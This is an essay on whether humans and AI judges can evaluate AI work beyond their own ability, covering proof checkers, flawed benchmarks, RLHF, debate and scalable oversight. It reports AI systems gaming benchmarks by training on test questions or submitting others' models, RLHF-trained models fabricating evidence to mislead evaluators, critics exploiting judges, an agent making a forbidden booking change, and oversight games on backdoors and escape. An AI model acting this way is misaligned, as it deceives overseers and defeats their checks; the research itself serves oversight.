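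Lean code alone is weaker evidence than a verified theorem, though. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the full proof. OpenAI had never said otherwise. As of mid-November, nobody had yet compared many of the other formal statements with the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect problems.

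### Correct, but does it matter?

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, whether it is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of 2 + 2 = 4. Someone else has to judge how much each result is worth, and that judgment can change quickly. Leech and colleagues called the October result about the zeta function unprecedented. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. This puts all the zeros in question at real part 1/2, which makes the October bound redundant for the zeta function, although its proof is still correct.

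A proof checker also does not check whether a proof credits the sources of its ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every result. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the results used earlier ideas without credit (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

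People can still judge the correctness, citations and exposition of proofs, at least short ones. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade five AI systems on ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but the experts thought only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine and cited earlier work adequately in seven. Its exposition was still weak, and a third of its answers received negative average scores for it. All ten problems had known solutions of at most twelve pages, so the reviewers were not yet working beyond their own ability.

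Proof checkers cannot settle whether solving more problems is the right goal, and some mathematicians think it is not. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for the work.

### Tests with no human ceiling

If a program can check the answers, a benchmark can use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a program checks each proposed solution. This works well when the answer is an object with some required property, because the program can test the object for that property. In March 2026 Epoch AI announced the first solution to one of these problems, by GPT-5.4 Pro.

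A related benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean so that it can also include problems whose answer is a proof. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and for at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

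This complements the labs' own announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom say are often "a numerator without a denominator". A lab that announces five solved problems may have tried ten or ten thousand. OpenAI did give a denominator in October, when it reported solving 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. But it chose the problems and the budget itself, so the figure can't be compared directly with another lab's.

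A test this hard has the opposite problem to saturation, because it can't separate the four models that scored zero, even if one is much better than the others. A score of two against zero is also weak evidence about which model is better. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, there would be about a one in four chance that a model chosen in advance had solved both. The two solutions do show that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

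Optimisation tasks avoid some of this because every improvement counts:

- ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, such as planning delivery routes. A program scores each solution, and contestants keep improving theirs until time runs out. An agent from Sakana AI, which helped create the benchmark, won one of the live contests in December 2025 against about 800 human entrants.
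- AlgoTune asks a model to speed up numerical programs while keeping their outputs correct. When Press and colleagues introduced it in 2025, their agent made programs 1.72 times as fast on average, mostly through superficial changes and not new algorithms.
- PostTrainBench gives an AI agent a small, untuned language model and ten hours on one graphics processor to improve its benchmark scores. In a March 2026 paper by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, the best agent reached 23%, against 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had tuned.

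These figures are early results, and newer models have probably passed some of them. The scoring will still work for those models because the human result is not the maximum score in any of these tasks. For example, an agent that beat the developers on PostTrainBench would score above 51%.

However, some tasks limit how far a system can outscore humans. If the shortest possible delivery route is 100 kilometres and the best human route is 102, even a vastly superhuman planner can improve on it by only 2%. The score would be accurate, but evaluators would need a harder map to measure how much better the planner was.

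### Code that passes its tests

Tests cover only a sample of what people want from code, even though software seems ideal for automatic checks because a program can run the code and record the result.

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for AI programming. It has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change to fix it. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that other features still work.

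In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (about 59%). For example, a test might require a particular function name that wasn't in the task description.

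Together, these faults can make a high score a bad sign. If all 82 faulty tasks rejected every fair solution, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 84%. A model could score higher only by knowing what the hidden tests required, most easily from having seen the answers.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects. METR reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for the reviewers' inconsistency, as they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The AI-written changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the share may be different now.

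A smaller METR study in 2025 found the same gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common faults included missing tests, missing documentation, and code that would be hard to maintain.

The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to address this gap. It grades a change by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison. The new standard is closer to what programmers want, but it is less independent of human judgment, and that independence was part of the appeal of automatic checks. If an AI system writes code that is better than a project's maintainers can appreciate, its grade will reflect the limits of their judgment.

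### The check and the goal

In all these cases, the program checks a proxy for the goal, such as a formal statement, a set of tests or a benchmark score. Even if the check is perfect, how useful the result is depends on how closely the proxy follows the goal. Medicine has the same problem when it uses test results in place of patients' health.

Stronger systems can widen the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure, because they are better at finding ways to satisfy only the proxy. On PostTrainBench, some agents trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that someone had already tuned and submitted it as their own work. The benchmark scored these models correctly, but the scores no longer showed how well the agents could train a model.

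Replacing software tests with formal proofs would not remove the gap. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list, and our formal specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. We can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Sorting is simple enough for these two requirements to capture everything we want from the result, but nobody knows how to write a complete set of requirements for a good website.

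## Can experts recognise answers better than their own?

When no program can check a result, people have to judge it, usually experts in the field. The breakdown thesis predicts that these experts will fail once a system's answers are better than their own. Benchmarks offer a way to test this, because their answer keys are written by experts. When a model disagrees with the key and is right, other experts can compare the two answers to see whether they recognise the model's as correct.

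### Physicists and the answer key

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for six physics benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (on research-level physics). Every question is meant to have a definite final answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored only 32.3% on CritPt, which did not match what physicists said about using such models in their work.

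Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics. Specialists reviewed all of CMT-Benchmark and 56 of CritPt's 70 questions, whatever mark the model had received. The reviewers sorted the failures by cause:

- **Model error:** the question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader marked it wrong.
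- **Benchmark error:** the question or its key is defective, for instance because the question leaves out a necessary assumption.

One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The answer key gives √6P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer. But the grading program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero.

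The answer key for one HLE-Physics question was wrong. In the question, one observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ14)/(1 − cos θ34), where θ14 is the angle between stars 1 and 4 for the second observer. The relative motion changes the products (1 − cos θ12)(1 − cos θ34) and (1 − cos θ14)(1 − cos θ23) by the same factor. The two products are equal for the first observer, so they are equal for the second. The ratio is therefore (1 − cos θ12)/(1 − cos θ23), or 1/(1 + √2/2), which equals 2 − √2.

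GPT-5.6-Sol gave that answer. The key's answer was −√2, and the reviewer found that its author had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. Even someone who knows no relativity can rule out −√2, because a cosine is never more than 1 and so the fraction can't be negative.

On the three benchmarks from public sources, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader, and the other four to the model. Ansari and colleagues then corrected the grading, repaired or dropped the flawed questions, and retested the models. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's scores, averaged over four attempts, or five for the original CritPt score.

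| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
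| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

When the experts looked, they could see where a model was right and the key was wrong, and where the model itself was wrong. On one question that it kept missing after the corrections, the model found the right three numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

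### How far to trust the new scores

The scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics. The reviewers dropped 86 of its 202 questions, and the model had failed all 86 in the run that supplied the audit. Dropping failed questions raises a score by itself. GPT-5.6-Sol's original 47.3% amounts to about 95 right answers. If all of those were among the 116 remaining questions, its score on them would be 82%, more than the 78.7% it got on the new test. The rise therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reviewers were right to call those 86 questions flawed.

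CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader both times. But they repaired 29 of the 49, and a repair that spells out an assumption might also make a question a little easier.

On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before anyone had repaired them. The choice of questions can't explain the gap between this and the score of 32.3% on 70 questions, which means about 23 right answers, or at most about 40% of 56. Most of the gap must come from the grading, but it is hard to say what went wrong. CritPt's official answers are unpublished, so the reviewers had to solve the questions themselves, and outsiders can't compare the two sets of answers. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. That is some reassurance,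 although the model, the questions and the grader were all different.

A larger gap in the audit is that on four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only answers that the grader had marked wrong. Nobody checked the 252 answers, out of 502, that the grader had accepted. If even 5% of those were wrong, the audit missed about 13 errors, more than the 12 model errors that reviewers found among the other 250. When a model's answer matches a mistake in the answer key, the grader accepts it, so an audit of disagreements can't find the error. SWE-bench Verified's auditors likewise concentrated on tasks that models often failed.

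The reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Of the 250 questions, 196 had two reviewers, who chose different causes for 56 of them. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader. In 22 cases (11%), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, and a third reviewer decided. All the reviewers could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

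These physicists could have worked out most of the answers themselves, given time. Recognising an answer that no physicist could have found is harder than recognising one that is better than a colleague's, and the audit provides little evidence about the harder task. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them.

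### Marking AI at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had a careful way to judge proofs before any AI system took part. Contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. The markers, called coordinators, work from confidential marking schemes, hear from national team leaders, and consult each other to keep the marks consistent. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2025, recalls a briefing that stressed that the process is not adversarial and that the aim is to agree on a score.

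In July 2025, Google DeepMind was among the first companies to have International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) coordinators mark and certify an AI model's solutions, which scored 35 out of 42 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI also announced a score of 35 for an experimental model.

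Not everyone involved thought the marking of AI solutions should be called official. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Coordinators who agreed did so without the usual consultation. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from the same month, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and says that someone outside the companies should set the rules.

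These are good reasons to want a better procedure, but they don't show that the marks were wrong. Both companies published their proofs, and readers who discussed the coordinator's post went through several and thought they were valid. One had solved the first problem in what they considered the natural way, and found Google's approach less intuitive but much neater in the end. Another wasn't sure it was neater overall, but liked its central lemma. At least on this small scale, people had no trouble appreciating a solution they had not thought of.

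The arrangements in 2026 sound stricter. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, said it sent its model's solutions to the organisers for grading and that the model scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

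Existing human marking therefore kept working as AI went from a good score to a perfect one. But the AI systems had caught up with the students, not with the examiners, who knew the solutions in advance and had written a marking scheme. A perfect score is also only a lower bound on ability, and Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* treats the 2026 results that way.

### Advice that doctors would mark wrong

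Physicists and Olympiad markers can follow a solution step by step. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim worries about fields where experts could not, and his main example is medicine.

Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans and find cancer on 50, but another 20 show early cancers that no doctor can see. Judged against the doctors' labels, a model that finds all 70 appears to have raised 20 false alarms, while one that copies the doctors gets a perfect score. Manheim compares this to having grandmasters grade a chess engine's moves. That would have worked well in 1970 but not by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

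An audit like the one in physics would identify the disputed scans, but it would not show that the better model was right. A physicist who doubts an answer key can redo the calculation, but a radiologist who looks again at one of those 20 scans still sees nothing. If the patients later develop cancer that doctors can detect, the model's record could be corrected, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check.

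When an AI system recommends a treatment, doctors may never find out whether it was right. If they believe the recommended drug would harm the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn what it would have done. A clinical trial could settle the question, but only if someone took the recommendation seriously enough to run one.

Manheim concludes that in most fields we won't know when AI systems become superhuman. This seems too strong, because a system can often give reasons. If it recommends an unusual drug because of an interaction that the doctors overlooked, they can look up the interaction, which puts them in much the same position as the physicists. His argument is much harder to answer when a system relies on a pattern it can't put into words, or on reasons the doctors can't check.

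### Answers trained to win approval

Reasons help evaluators only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones, and training can make this harder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Training favours outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes rate wrong answers highly because they sound right, the model being trained may learn to produce more of them.

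In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Evaluators who could read the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

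After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Approval of wrong answers about stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, so evaluators caught fewer of these errors than they would have by guessing at random. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and their faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that the student evaluators wrote.

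Much of this may have come from faults in the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never received the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by making its answers sound correct.

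Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of the truth. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

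The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does much less to weaken the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers when the arguments came from a model trained to sound right. The faulty set-up resembles the situation in the breakdown thesis, because the reward came from a judge that could not tell right answers from wrong ones. One important difference is that a superhuman model would usually have the information it needed to answer correctly.

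The three-minute time limit also matters. An average story was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to skim and rely on the model's argument. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar habits in another group of people who evaluated language models. They skimmed or looked for keywords, and when an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in its gaps and explain away its contradictions.

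Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt problems to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, to guard against this kind of reading. This takes far longer than three minutes, and only reviewers who know how to approach the problem can do it.

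## Can AI assistance make weaker judges good enough?

Evaluators who couldn't have found an answer themselves, or who have only minutes to read it, might still judge it well with help from another AI system. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) gives the example of a language model that has written a whole code base. Reviewers are bad at finding subtle bugs in that much code. But if a second model points to a line and supplies an input that makes it fail, a reviewer can check the claim by running the input and reading the line. As Christiano also argued, confirming a bug takes far less skill than finding it.

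Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to let people supervise work they could not judge alone. These methods are meant to counter the premise that people's ability to judge is roughly fixed.

Leike imagines tasks in levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided and level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Writing the code base is a level-two task because people can check each bug report themselves. On level three, a bug report might depend on a test case so complicated that people need another assistant to check it. Leike doesn't know how to tell which level a task is on. This matters because at higher levels the assistant does work people can't check directly, so they have to know when to trust it.

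Even on level two, confirming the bugs an assistant reports doesn't show that none are left. If the assistant reports no others, how strongly that suggests there are none depends on how good it is at finding bugs, and somebody has to measure that.

### Testing the help

Experimenters need to know the correct verdicts to test whether an assistant helps people judge work that is beyond them. In an experimental design called sandwiching, experts provide those verdicts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles in this design: a non-expert who can neither do the task nor judge it unaided, a model that can do the task but may not do it as the non-expert wants, and an expert who can judge the result reliably.

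For example, members of the public might answer medical questions with a model's help, and doctors would supply the correct answers. If the public get 50% right alone and 75% with help, the help closes half the gap between them and the doctors. In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes that result and two attempts to build on it.

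Leike points out that sandwiching works only where reliable experts exist. It can show that AI assistance makes up for missing expertise, but it is a further assumption that the same assistance would work on tasks beyond every expert's ability.

Leike suggests planting flaws instead. An experimenter takes a model's answer, makes a second version with a subtle error, and shows each evaluator one of the two at random. Only some evaluators get AI help. Because the experimenter already knows where the planted error is, nobody has to be expert enough to find it in order to score the evaluators. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators, or their assistants, might learn to recognise signs of tampering rather than errors. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult.

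In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries together with critiques written by a language model. The critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries written by models and by people, including some where people had planted errors on purpose (reviewed in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that AI critics also helped people find flaws in code written by models, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether people keep up therefore depends on whether models get better at criticising answers faster than their answers get harder to criticise.

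### How debate works

A critic that earns a reward for every fault it reports has a reason to invent some. Debate gives somebody else a reason to expose the invention. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and in its basic form it has four steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposing answers to a question.
2. They argue for a fixed number of turns, and each can attack what the other has said.
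3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gains reward and the loser loses it.

The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Chess shows how a debate can shrink a large question to a small one. Take the mate in five whose full proof runs to 810,000 lines of play. Suppose Alice claims that White can force it and Bob disagrees. Alice names White's first move, Bob names the reply he thinks is best, and they continue until White's fifth move. The judge then checks that the moves were legal and that Black is in checkmate, which requires only knowing the rules.

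If Alice is right, she can answer every reply Bob makes, and if she is wrong, Bob always has a reply that avoids the mate. So if both play perfectly, the judge reaches the right verdict from a single line of play.

Irving and colleagues used the same idea to show how much a judge can gain from debate. On its own, a judge limited to quick calculations can decide the problems in P. It can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP if given a proof to check. After hearing two debaters who have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

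The proof narrows a dispute about a long computation to one step. Suppose Alice claims that a program with 100 bits of memory will eventually answer "yes". The program could pass through as many as 2^100 states, too many for anyone to follow. Alice states what the memory will contain halfway through. If her claim about the whole computation is false, her claim about at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half. After about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

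PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, the class that includes claims such as "this formula has no solution." In a debate, the opponent can challenge such a claim by giving a counterexample. If a perfect opponent can't produce one, there isn't one. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP but have not proved it.

A judge who can't perceive a distinction, like the coarse judges in Mahran's theory, can sometimes confirm that it exists by testing a single untrusted adviser. In a standard example, a colour-blind judge can't tell a red ball from a green one, but the adviser says they differ. The judge hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. An adviser who saw no difference would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row, so twenty correct answers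 are strong evidence that the balls differ.

In an interactive proof, the judge asks questions that the adviser cannot predict. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can solve every problem in PSPACE, as debate can. But his method turns the question into algebra, so it needs an exact formula. Debate needs only a judge who can settle the last point in dispute, which could be a matter of ordinary human judgment.

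The theorem about debate makes the strong assumptions that both debaters argue perfectly and that both are trying to win. If Bob plays chess badly, Alice's false claim succeeds. The theorem also assumes that the question can be narrowed to a final point and that the judge makes no mistakes about that point. Neither is guaranteed for a question like whether a new tax is fair. Real debates may also involve arguments too long for anyone to check. Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Elasky and colleagues describe a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with vastly more.

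### Debates in front of people

The early experiments mostly used a reading comprehension test. The debaters could read a story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Short debates didn't help the judge. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models did help weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

In the same year, Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks where the judge had all the information. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate then did not do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. This suggests that some of the benefit came from the evidence the debaters quoted. Someone evaluating a superhuman system may instead have all the evidence but not understand it.

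Two newer studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims. A debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements about a subject, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or talked to a single adviser, and picked again. About half started out with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

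The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. Fifteen more right answers is a real gain, but the debate group started ten points behind the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points. Groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in four even if debate and the adviser worked equally well.

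Accuracy of 58% on a choice between two statements is also too low for most purposes. Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from this kind of judgment. When they combined several people's verdicts on a debate and gave confident people more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not help. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A developer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

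The experimenters handicapped the single adviser in these comparisons by making it argue for the false statement half the time. *Confirmation bias* compares more elaborate help with consulting a strong model that gives its own view. In its two studies with human participants, the extra help brought no overall advantage. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which any such method, with human judges, had beaten a modern frontier model that was free to choose its answer. Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't fill this gap, since their adviser couldn't choose which answer to defend. But comparing debate with a model that answers freely isn't entirely fair to debate, because people want debate for cases where they can't rely on a model to give its honest view. An adviser that has to defend falsehoods stands in for such a model.

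Debate also rewards whatever persuades the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Slanted styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Developers need far more judgments than people can supply, so they often use a weaker AI model as the judge. Researchers can then vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, which they can't do with people.

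Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

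A critic seemed to help only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic to read. Both conditions make sense, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gap in problem-solving ability did not explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, against 62.5% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro model it was judging, and its score still rose by 14 points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so developers may be able to skip the rebuttals.

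Carro and colleagues' AI judges had mixed results too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%.

These experiments used models as debaters without training them to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did include that training. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker judge, which could solve only about two thirds of similar problems itself, rewarded its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One would expect much the same from training on human approval.

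Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The critic thus provided 45% of the possible gain, though that is only about two percentage points. The lasting reliability matters more than the gain, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop and would train past the peak.

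Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining anything complicated. Kenton and colleagues also report that a similar experiment by another team raised accuracy but produced a critic that exploited the judge with spurious objections.

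*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the Elo rating system from chess to estimate how large the gap between an overseer and a stronger AI system can get before oversight fails. If one player is rated d points above another, the weaker player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%.

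Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They measured how skill in each role grew with a model's general ability, then estimated how often an overseer could succeed when the system it oversees is 400 points stronger:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
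| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. The estimates are even lower for larger gaps.

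Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. It is more encouraging that better models made better judges, while better debaters did not win more often. I would put little weight on the exact percentages because the models are old, the planted faults were often obvious to people, and a model that role-plays an escape may act differently from one that really tries.

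Developers don't seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in October that there was no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

### AI judges on their own

Companies do use simpler AI judges, which grade a system's output without a critic. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well this works for customer service. In the benchmark tau2-bench, AI agents talk to simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's records. In one case, an agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the AI judge passed it.

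Im and a colleague marked 120 of the 2,160 conversations by hand and weighted them to represent the rest. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with them about whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 58.4% of cases. Passing every conversation would have produced 56.8% agreement. The judge passed work they had failed in 39.9% of cases and failed work they had passed in 1.8%, so it caught only about one in thirteen of the failures they found.

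The judge also gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice. Repeating a test therefore does little to show whether the judge is right.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. It agreed with the human markers in 73.7% of cases, wrongly passed 13.1% and wrongly failed 13.2%. It still passed 6 of 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the records. When Im gave it the company's policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human markers considered entirely correct. A simple program that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. However, someone must specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the program can't check whether a change was the correct one.

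Other studies found the same tendency to approve. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60 to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had AI judges look for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The judges mostly missed these solutions on problems that were too hard for the judges themselves. The breakdown thesis predicts this pattern for human evaluators, and here it appeared in AI judges.

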